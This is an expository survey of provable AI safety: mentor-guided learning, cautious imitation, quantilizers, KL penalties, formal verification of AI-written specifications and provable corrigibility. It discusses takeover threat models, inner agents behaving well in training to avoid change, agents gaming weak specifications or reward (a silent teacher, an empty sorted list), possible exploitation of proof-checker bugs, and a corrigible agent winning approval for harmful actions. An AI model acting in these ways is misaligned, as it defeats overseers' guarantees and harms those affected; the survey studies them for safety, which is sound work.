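The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. To decide when to ask, it relies on *local generalisation*, the assumption that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the mentor's action from situation $x'$ in situation $x$ changes the payoff by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

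Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is always safe. Their proof divides the situations into many small sections, each with one perfectly safe action and one slightly risky one. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with $L = 1$. A wrong action never carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk. But the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and gets about half of them wrong, so its chance of surviving all the rounds is about 0.001%.

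The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary no-regret setting. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the candidate policies, and updates it with the mentor's answers to occasional random questions. Hedge proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor answered with that action, and asks again if even that one is too different. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the risk of each. When a single number describes the situation, the bounds look like this (with $L = 1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms):

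| Rounds | Mistakes | Extra risk per mistake | Total extra risk | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 100 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.01 | 10% |
| $10^{12}$ | 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ | 0.0001 | 1% |

An agent with a longer horizon makes more mistakes, but they are much less risky because it sets a stricter distance threshold from the start. Their total risk can therefore be smaller when the horizon is longer, although within a single run the total never falls from one round to the next.

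Ordinary no-regret bounds are too weak here because they require only the average regret to vanish. An extra risk of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round vanishes as $T$ grows, but over a million rounds it is 0.001 per round, which leaves practically no chance of survival. The total risk has to vanish. With a safe mentor, an agent that is certain to press right at some point has a regret of 1, no matter when it does so, and fails. The worst agent that passes is safe but may be useless, because only catastrophes count in the model. An agent can pass by doing nothing if doing nothing is safe.

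### When one wrong turn lasts forever

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds rewards and lets actions change all later situations. The mentor and the agent start in the same state and then act separately, and regret is the mentor's total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor ends up in "Heaven" and the agent in "Hell", the agent's regret grows at every remaining step.

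The same kind of algorithm works here, and the proof gives a second reason why total risk must shrink to zero: a single mistake can lose the agent the reward from all $T$ steps. Plaut and colleagues show that the regret in reward is at most $T+1$ times a bound on the total regret in the catastrophe model. If that bound shrinks to zero, the regret in reward grows more slowly than $T$. In this step of the proof, they treat any change in where the agent ends up as a possible catastrophe. They can do this because the agent never sees payoffs, so one run of the algorithm satisfies the bound for every payoff function that allows local generalisation.

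The average regret per step shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it reaches 1% after $10^8$ steps when $n = 1$, but only after $10^{44}$ steps when $n = 10$. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls equally slowly, because its questions have to cover the whole space of situations. Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of examples could help a lot.

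The reward guarantee alone doesn't rule out a late disaster. In the two-button world, an agent that copies the mentor for all but the last $\sqrt{T}$ steps and then presses right has regret of only $0.6\sqrt{T}$. Over a million steps, it loses 600 out of 600,000 units of reward. The catastrophe guarantee rules out this agent, and the algorithm meets both guarantees.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning had already achieved a regret bound in worlds with traps, for finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. The agent uses a variant of Thompson sampling, plus a routine that decides which actions to delegate to the adviser. According to Cohen and colleagues' paper on curiosity, the agent takes an action in a given state only if it has seen the adviser take it there. In the two-button world, one delegated press is enough to establish that left is safe.

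The adviser has to avoid traps, but needs to take the best action only some of the time. Suppose the two-button world had a third button that gave a reward of 0.9, and the adviser pressed it 1% of the time and the left button otherwise. The adviser's average reward would be 0.603 per step, but Kosoy's agent could learn to press the third button every time. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm never uses rewards, so it can only aim to match its mentor.

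Kosoy's approach relies on states recurring so that the agent can eventually ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues object that the real world never presents exactly the same state twice. Kosoy's approach also requires the designer to choose the discount factor in advance, and discounting gives little weight to late disasters, such as the one that occurs when the agent presses left 500 times and then right.

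### Leaving exploration to the mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee for general computable environments, after proving that asymptotically optimal agents explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. When it acts by itself, it takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It explores only by handing control to the mentor, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to do so. Because its priors leave only a finite amount of information to gain, its probability of deferring falls to zero. With suitable discounting, Mentee also does at least as well as the mentor in the limit:

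$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left(V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_t) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_t)\right) \ge 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

This guarantee is permissive for the same reasons as asymptotic optimality. An agent that presses right at the first step and then runs Mentee from scratch still meets it. Mentee has no reason to press right as an experiment, but it might do so because it wrongly expects a reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe.

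Mentee's test environment was a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps (±2.5 percentage points). So even a mentor with no skill at finding rewards can be enough for Mentee to do well, at least in a small world where the mentor knows every trap.

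Instead of taking over, a mentor could watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise every danger. But people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are too complicated or unfamiliar to occur to them. If the agent started such a sequence, the mentor might not recognise the danger.

### Imitating the cautious way

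An imitator tries only to act as a *demonstrator* would, and doesn't pursue reward. Earlier theory assumed that the task restarts, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) drops this assumption.

Their imitator gives a weight to each possible model of the demonstrator and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step:

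1. It shortlists the models with enough weight. A threshold $\alpha$ controls how long the list is.
2. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any model on the list gives it.
3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose one model on the list assigns probability 0.9 to left and 0.1 to right, and another assigns probability 1 to left. The imitator then presses left with probability 0.9, asks with probability 0.1, and never presses right by itself.

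As long as the true model is on the list, the imitator can't give an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Asking the demonstrator to choose the action adds at most the same probability again. At any step, the imitator can therefore at most double the chance of an action the demonstrator might take, and an action the demonstrator would never take has zero probability. If the true model has a prior weight of $w$, the chance that it ever drops off the list is at most $\alpha/w$. With $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, this bound is 1%.

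This guarantee does well when we search for the worst agent that satisfies it. If the demonstrator never presses right, then with 99% probability no agent built this way presses right at any step, including the first.

Disasters that the demonstrator might cause are harder to bound, because doubling a small probability at many steps can make it large. Questions therefore have to become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $k$ is the number of actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

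$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \le k\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

In their toy example, an imitator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. Some clients insist on a Michelin star every time, and a client quits once the choices clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 models of the human agent who normally does the job. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it consulted the human agent about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit.

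The theorem is far too weak to establish this result. If all the models start with equal weight, the right side is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, but the left side can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. A similar theorem bounds the chance of a disaster that the demonstrator might cause. In this example, it is vacuous unless the demonstrator's own chance of causing the disaster has more than $10^{19}$ zeros after the decimal point. Cohen and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can improve these bounds. The current bounds are useful mainly for things the demonstrator would never do.

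### Whether a good imitator could be dangerous

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue informally that a much more capable imitator that gained total control over humanity and let it die out would be a very bad imitator, because it would be easy to tell apart from a human. They reason that no human has ever gained such control, and that very few who gained it would let humanity die out. They also answer six objections, most of which suppose that something inside the imitator starts to pursue its own goals.

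The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises two of the objections. The first is that predicting people well may require deciding what to think about, and a component that makes those decisions might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected a computation that ends with the prediction. They argue that the simplest account of the choices' effects also ends there, so the component has no reason to make plans for the outside world. Yudkowsky's second objection is that an imitator that can simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would simulate the plans humans make, and that computing a plan is not the same as carrying it out.

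David Krueger objects that "achieve X" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and achieve X by any means. But no human has ever taken over the world just to be sure of achieving something, so the training data distinguish the two. Gwern Branwen imagines a model continuing a story about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter point out that the model is imitating a human author, who can describe a takeover but can't write a plan that would work.

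Paul Christiano objects that a good predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are sending the data it receives and will later insert errors that serve their own ends. Those beings would have to pick our world from some range of worlds worth influencing. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis that samples directly from that range explains the data equally well, and is simpler because it leaves out the beings.

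Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe an inner agent that behaves well in training so that training won't change it. Cohen and Hutter argue that, in an imitator, such an agent would do nothing during training except approve an imitation that another part of the network had computed, so training would tend to replace the agent with a constant "yes". They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on the network's design.

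The replies make each story less likely, but several replies rely on a preference for simple explanations, which doesn't always favour the intended explanation. The basic argument also compares the imitator with a single human. A million fast copies of a faithful imitator could together have more power than any human has ever had, so the fact that nobody has taken over the world is weaker evidence about what they would do.

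Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to agents trained to plan for long-term reward, which they consider dangerous. This matters for language models because developers usually train them first to predict human text and then for reward.

### Choosing from the best of what a person might do

An imitator can't do much better than the person it copies. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a person might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

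Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the person takes action $a$. The quantilizer ranks the actions by utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to $q$, and divides those probabilities by $q$ so that they add up to 1. Its own probabilities therefore satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

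Let the cost be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise. If the person causes a disaster one time in a million and $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer causes a disaster at most one time in ten thousand. It reaches this limit if its utility function ranks every disaster among the best 1% of actions.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are disastrous. No other agent with the same protection against every possible cost can expect a higher utility than the quantilizer, because such an agent can multiply the probability of each action by at most $1/q$, and the quantilizer already does this for the best actions.

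The bound applies to a single choice, so over 10,000 independent choices the chance of at least one disaster could rise to 63%, compared with 1% for the person. The agent also has to choose a whole plan at once for the bound to cover that plan. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual actions in a row, and the person takes each with a probability of 1%. The person would then complete the sequence with a probability of one in a million. But if the agent quantilizes each action separately with $q = 0.01$, and its utility function ranks the unusual action first every time, it will cause the disaster with certainty.

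### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers of language models use a related method. They penalise the model for moving away from a *base policy*, usually the original text predictor, while training it for reward. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)},$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\beta$ the base policy. The unit is called a *nat*.

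A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, from its base policy. An agent within the same limit can be far worse. If the base policy causes a disaster with probability one in a million, the agent can cause it 38% of the time and otherwise act like the base policy. With a limit of 10 nats, it can cause the disaster 76% of the time. This is possible because a KL limit restricts only an average, while a quantilizer limits how much the probability of each action can rise. A KL limit is completely reliable only for actions that the base policy never takes, because giving such an action any probability makes the divergence infinite.

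Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this protection disappears if the base policy is only a learned imitation of the person. Suppose the person never presses right and the imitator does so 0.1% of the time. The imitator is very accurate, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.001 nats. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

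An ideal Bayesian imitator has a more serious problem in new situations. For every hypothesis about the person, it also considers a twin, in which the person behaves identically until some event happens for the first time and then starts to maximise the agent's reward. The twin's program is longer than the original's only by descriptions of the event, the reward function and the target level of reward, plus a little fixed code. Until the event happens, no amount of data can distinguish the twin from the original.

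If the additions take 20 bits, the twins have about a millionth of the weight. Once the event happens, the agent can maximise reward for a total penalty of about 14 nats, no matter how long it continues or how safe the person is. Cohen and colleagues also prove that more training data hardly helps. The simplest event that has yet to happen gets harder to describe over time, but this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

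Other measures, such as *total variation distance*, can be worse. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent can have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that the base policy would never cause, even if the base policy is the person's real behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the theory with Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher, with a reward based on how positive a separate classifier rated the student's replies. The agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Switching to silence used most of the agent's budget, and staying silent used almost none. With 10 nats, the agent switched less reliably.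 GPT-3.5, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. Silence was no rarer in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small divergence per token gives little reassurance. The experiment supports the claim that predictors give too much weight to simple, inhuman behaviour, and that training for reward can find it. It doesn't test whether the behaviour found would include seizing control.

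The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy. As long as the true model is on its list, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, so an agent within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the person. This restores the protection against anything the person would never do. But if the person causes a disaster one time in a million, an agent within 10 nats could still cause it up to 76% of the time. The agent must also be free to ask for help instead of acting, since it may have no action that keeps it within the limit. Nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote. Where catastrophe is possible, they were reluctant to recommend a group of neural networks as a substitute without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

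### What the guarantees take for granted

Every method in the table needs a suitable person. All except the quantilizer also need both a way to notice unfamiliar situations and a set of hypotheses that includes the truth:

| Method | The person | Sign that a situation is unfamiliar | What the hypotheses must include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge with a distance check | Almost never causes a catastrophe | No similar earlier answer | The mentor's policy |
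| Delegative reinforcement learning | Never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action | The adviser has not taken this action here | The true environment |
| Mentee | Explores safely | The agent expects to learn something | The true environment and the mentor's policy |
| Cautious imitator | Never causes the disaster in question | The shortlisted models disagree | The demonstrator's policy |
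| Quantilizer | Rarely causes a disaster | None | Nothing, if it draws on the person's real behaviour |

Comparing an agent with a mentor who causes disasters is worthless, because the agent can cause them too and still have no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a high-stakes use of AI, it may be better not to use AI there. Even a mentor with a good safety record may not be enough, since the agent's actions can lead to situations the mentor has never faced.

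An agent needs the right measure of similarity to recognise unfamiliar situations, because it won't ask about a trap that it mistakes for a familiar situation. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent would have to treat the two spots as very different. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues only has to measure how far a situation is from earlier ones, but it has to do this perfectly, and they describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem.

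An imitator can also fail to ask for help because its models leave out a hypothesis. Suppose none of them allows for a warning light that has never come on. When the light comes on, the demonstrator would press left, but every model on the shortlist predicts that they would press right. Because the models agree, the imitator presses right without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that a computer model will never match a real person exactly. They think it plausible that a close approximation would still keep disasters unlikely, but they leave the proof to later research.

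## Proofs that a system meets a specification

In *formal verification*, the designer writes down a requirement, called a *specification*, and proves that the system always meets it. The proof covers every situation in the designer's model of the world, so it is a stronger guarantee than a low error rate on a sample of tests.

### A model, a specification and a proof

Take a warehouse robot that works near people:

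1. The *model* describes how the world behaves. People move at most 2 metres per second. The robot notices them immediately, and when it brakes it stops within half a second and rolls at most 0.5 metres.
2. The *specification* is that the robot never touches anyone while it is moving.
3. The *proof* shows that the robot's program meets the specification in the model. The robot brakes as soon as anyone is 1.5 metres away. In the half-second of braking, the person covers at most 1 metre and the robot 0.5, so it has stopped by the time they could touch.

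*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer usually does the checking because there are so many steps. Once a proof passes, people don't need to trust the person or AI that wrote it, but they still have to trust the checking program, the model of the system and the specification.

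Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 2.5 metres while the robot brakes, so the robot can hit them even though the proof is correct. The specification also has gaps, since a robot that never moves would meet it, as would one that throws boxes at people.

### True for the wrong reason

A common requirement for hardware is that every request gets a response. Engineers write it as

$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{response}),$$

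where $G$ means "at every step" and $F$ means "now or at some later step". *Model checking* is an automatic method that explores everything a model can do and reports whether such a formula holds. If somebody has forgotten to connect the input wire, no request can ever arrive, and the model checker reports that the formula holds.

*Vacuity detection* changes part of a formula and runs the model checker again to find out whether the formula holds only trivially. For example, if a formula requires every request to get a response, replacing the response with $\text{false}$ gives $G(\text{request} \rightarrow \text{false})$, which means that no request ever arrives. If this new formula also holds, the original holds regardless of how the system responds to requests.

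| System | Original formula | With an impossible response |
|---|---|---|
| Input wire disconnected | Holds | Holds, so the first verdict was vacuous |
| Grants every request within three steps | Holds | Fails |
| Refuses every request | Holds | Fails |
| Responds to every request after a billion steps | Holds | Fails |

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM introduced the method in 1997. They reported that about 20% of formulas typically held trivially in the first checks of a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the design's environment. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to a much larger class of formulas. But a system can pass the test and still be useless, as in the last two rows, because the formula sets no deadline and doesn't require the response to help anyone.

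Machine learning has a similar case in *certified robustness*, a proof that no small change to an input can change a classifier's answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed a classifier that adds random bell-shaped noise of size $\sigma$ to its input many times and gives the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p > 1/2$ under the noise, no change to the input smaller than

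$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter it, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, this radius is about 0.64. A classifier that answers "healthy" whatever the scan shows has $p = 1$, so its radius is infinite.

Researchers therefore usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs on which the answer is both correct and provably stable. With a thousand equally common classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores only 0.1%. But if 99% of patients are healthy, one that always answers "healthy" has a certified accuracy of 99% at every radius, and it misses every patient who is ill.

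### Specifications that AI writes

AI systems now write code together with a proof that it meets a specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,504 specifications and found that models at the time could do this for 27% of tasks in the language Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. On an older test that only required proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

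A few of the specifications had trivial solutions. One was meant to require a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, but a model satisfied it by returning an empty list, which is sorted and has no duplicates. The specification should also have required the output to contain the input's elements.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu et al., 2026) measured how well AI agents turn problem descriptions into formal specifications, using 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. A correct specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. For example, if a program must find the position of the first 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, a specification that requires only the position of a 20 would wrongly accept the position of the last one.

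Agarwal and colleagues turned the specifications into programs they could run on concrete cases. Many of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs came from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break each other's solutions. The table shows the share of specifications that passed.

| Model | Accepted every valid case | Also rejected every invalid case |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
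| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

About a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every valid case also accepted something invalid. Accepting invalid inputs is less serious than accepting wrong outputs, because it only makes the program handle more cases, whereas accepting wrong outputs allows a wrong program to satisfy the specification. These models have more capable successors, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

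Writing a good specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex, when asked for ordinary code, solved 153 of the 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. When it judged its own work, it approved 49 of 191 specifications that tests had shown to be wrong.

A verifier doesn't flag a specification for being too weak, because a weak specification is easier to meet. In an example from *Spec-Harness* (2026), an AI wrote a specification for a function that swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and leaves other characters alone. The specification covered only lower-case input and required only that the output be some capital letter. A program that turned every lower-case letter into "A" would meet it. The verifier accepted this specification, as well as an empty one.

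One remedy is to plant bugs in the program and count how many of the altered programs the verifier rejects. Vacuity detection alters the specification instead of the system. On a measure of this kind, the weak specification scores 0.36 and an exact one 0.94. The empty specification should score 0 but scores 0.09, because the verifier can't prove a range check in some of the altered code, which counts as catching a bug.

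Another remedy is to add concrete examples and check whether the specification implies the right answer for them. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compares AI-written specifications for 110 programs with experts' versions. In some cases the verifier accepted the code even though the specification was too weak, and the examples revealed this. Examples that should fail caught a few more mistakes.

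Contest problems come with thousands of human-made tests, which most software lacks. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) extends the comparison to 420 tasks from 121 real projects, with a high-quality reference specification for each. Automatic scoring is hard because people can write the same requirement in many ways.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of Lean, on the 20th. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function of complex numbers, $\zeta$, equals zero, and its statement fits on one line:

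$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne 1,\quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal version in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, more than a year earlier (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), so nobody could have tailored it to the proof.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly the theorem stated in Mathlib. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the proof relies only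 on Lean's three standard axioms.

Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner hadn't seen any AI do this without being asked, but built a checker with a formal proof of correctness. It was one of two such checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

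Every valid proof that meets this specification establishes the same fact, so any of them is enough for someone who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true. A bad proof may be much less useful for understanding why it is true, and mathematicians still have to extract the new ideas from 17 million lines. The result also doesn't depend on a model of the physical world.

Other computer-checked theorems need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because it allows all the numbers to be 0. Nobody could prove that version, so a proof rules out mistakes that make a true theorem false, but not mistakes that make the theorem weaker. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result, though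 OpenAI had never claimed it did.

A statement can also be too long to check by eye. The Xena blog describes a verified classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Even in Alpöge's release, the extension to a wider family of functions uses statements written for the release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that two of these statements would be false with a slightly looser inequality.

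### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes applying formal verification to AI that acts in the world. The designers would write a model of the world and a safety specification. A verifier would then have to prove that the AI's plans meet the specification in the model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

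Since then, the most progress has been on proofs. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI has produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the length of a proof is no longer the obstacle it was in 2024. Specifications have improved less, as the results on AI-written ones show. Neither advance supplies the model of the world needed to prove things about a city or a human body, which, unlike a program, doesn't come with an exact mathematical meaning.

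Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, but that nobody has good enough models and measurements of the physical world to get equally strong guarantees about what will happen in it.

We can calculate how good the model has to be. Suppose that, in every situation the AI can reach, the model's probabilities for the next step differ from the true ones by at most $\delta$ in total variation distance. Then over $T$ steps,

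$$P_{\text{world}}(\text{harm}) \le P_{\text{model}}(\text{harm}) + T\delta.$$

If the proof shows that harm is impossible in the model, and $\delta$ is one in a million, the chance of harm over 10,000 steps is at most 1%. If $\delta$ is one in ten thousand, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. No proof inside the model can establish $\delta$, so people have to estimate it from observations. An AI that does new things will reach situations they have never observed.

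As with a learned reward, a strong search for plans makes errors in the model more dangerous. If throwing boxes helps the warehouse robot finish sooner, and the model leaves out that a thrown box can injure a person, the search may well find a plan that involves throwing boxes.

One answer is to make the model pessimistic. If it allows people to move at 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter, the proof covers the runner. But the robot must then brake whenever anyone is within 7 metres, so in a busy warehouse it would hardly move. Another answer is to watch for observations that contradict the model and switch to a fallback, such as stopping. This works if stopping is safe and the contradiction appears before any harm occurs. Both are reasonable for a machine in a controlled space, but much harder to rely on for an AI that advises millions of people.

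### Provable corrigibility

Instead of modelling everything people value, one could try to prove only that an AI remains under their control. An AI is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, which appeared at a workshop of the AAAI conference in January 2026, starts from five conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. The AI must:

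1. shut down when asked;
2. not stop people from pressing the off button;
3. not try to get the button pressed;
4. build only successors and helpers that also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal.

In Nayebi's basic game, an assistant can act at once (which disables the off switch), turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to approve it. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, $\alpha_1U_1 + \cdots + \alpha_5U_5$. From highest weight to lowest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects on things the designer has listed, and doing the task.

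The theorem for a single round states that if the weights are far enough apart, every optimal assistant waits, preserves the switch, tells the truth and avoids the listed side effects, and pursues its task only within those limits. The proof compares acting with waiting. Waiting gains $2\alpha_1$ from the first utility and can lose at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ from the others, where $B$ is the largest possible task utility. The assistant therefore always waits if

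$$\Delta_1 = 2\alpha_1 - 2\alpha_3 - \alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5 > 0.$$

Similar margins, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$, ensure that it tells the truth and avoids side effects. The fourth condition, about successors, applies only when there are several rounds.

A real assistant would have learned its utilities imperfectly and might not plan perfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in its learned total utility, and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the amount by which its plan falls short of the best one. The probability that it acts without approval, lies or causes a listed side effect is then at most

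$$(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}})\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right).$$

For example, the weights could be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with $B = 1$ and a smallest possible side effect of 0.5. The margins are then 1, 5 and 0.5. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%. The abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible history, which a low average doesn't establish.

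### Many rounds and the worst corrigible agent

The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It applies to an assistant that maximises a discounted total, and it requires every margin to exceed

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5).$$

The third margin is at most $\alpha_4$, while the bracket is more than $4\alpha_4$, so $\gamma$ has to be below 1/9. Including the first margin lowers the limit to 1/11. The assistant must therefore give the next round less than a tenth of the weight it gives the current one. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when $\gamma$ is at least 1/2, but the theorem doesn't cover that range.

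The bound on failure also contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \cdots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for $T$ rounds. At ten rounds this factor is more than 2.5 billion for every permitted $\gamma$, so the bound is vacuous unless the errors are smaller than about $\alpha_4$ divided by 2.5 billion. The factor is this large because, with discounting, a failure in the tenth round barely lowers the total, so an almost optimal plan can include one. An assistant that solved each round separately would avoid this problem, since the first four utilities concern only the current round. By the single-round theorem, its chance of failure would grow at most in proportion to the number of rounds.

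A second part of the theorem concerns gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the assistant commits none of the failures above, the chance that this loss exceeds $\lambda$ within $T$ rounds is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/(2T)}$. For $\lambda = 0.9$ and $T = 10$, the bound is 96%. A third part states that people benefit overall, but its condition requires the worst round to be worth at least $B$, the most any round can be worth, in which case it allows no error.

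Even with no errors, the worst corrigible agent can do harm in every round. Nayebi proves this with an example in which acting has a utility of −2, staying off has −1, and a careless person approves everything. The assistant waits, tells the truth, gets approval and takes the harmful action. The single-round theorem holds for any bounded task utility, including one that rewards harm. An assistant with that utility would choose the message most likely to get a harmful proposal approved from the truthful ones its other utilities permit. In the two-button world, it could propose pressing the right-hand button. If the designer's list covers only the off switch and the assistant's own values, the press has no listed side effect.

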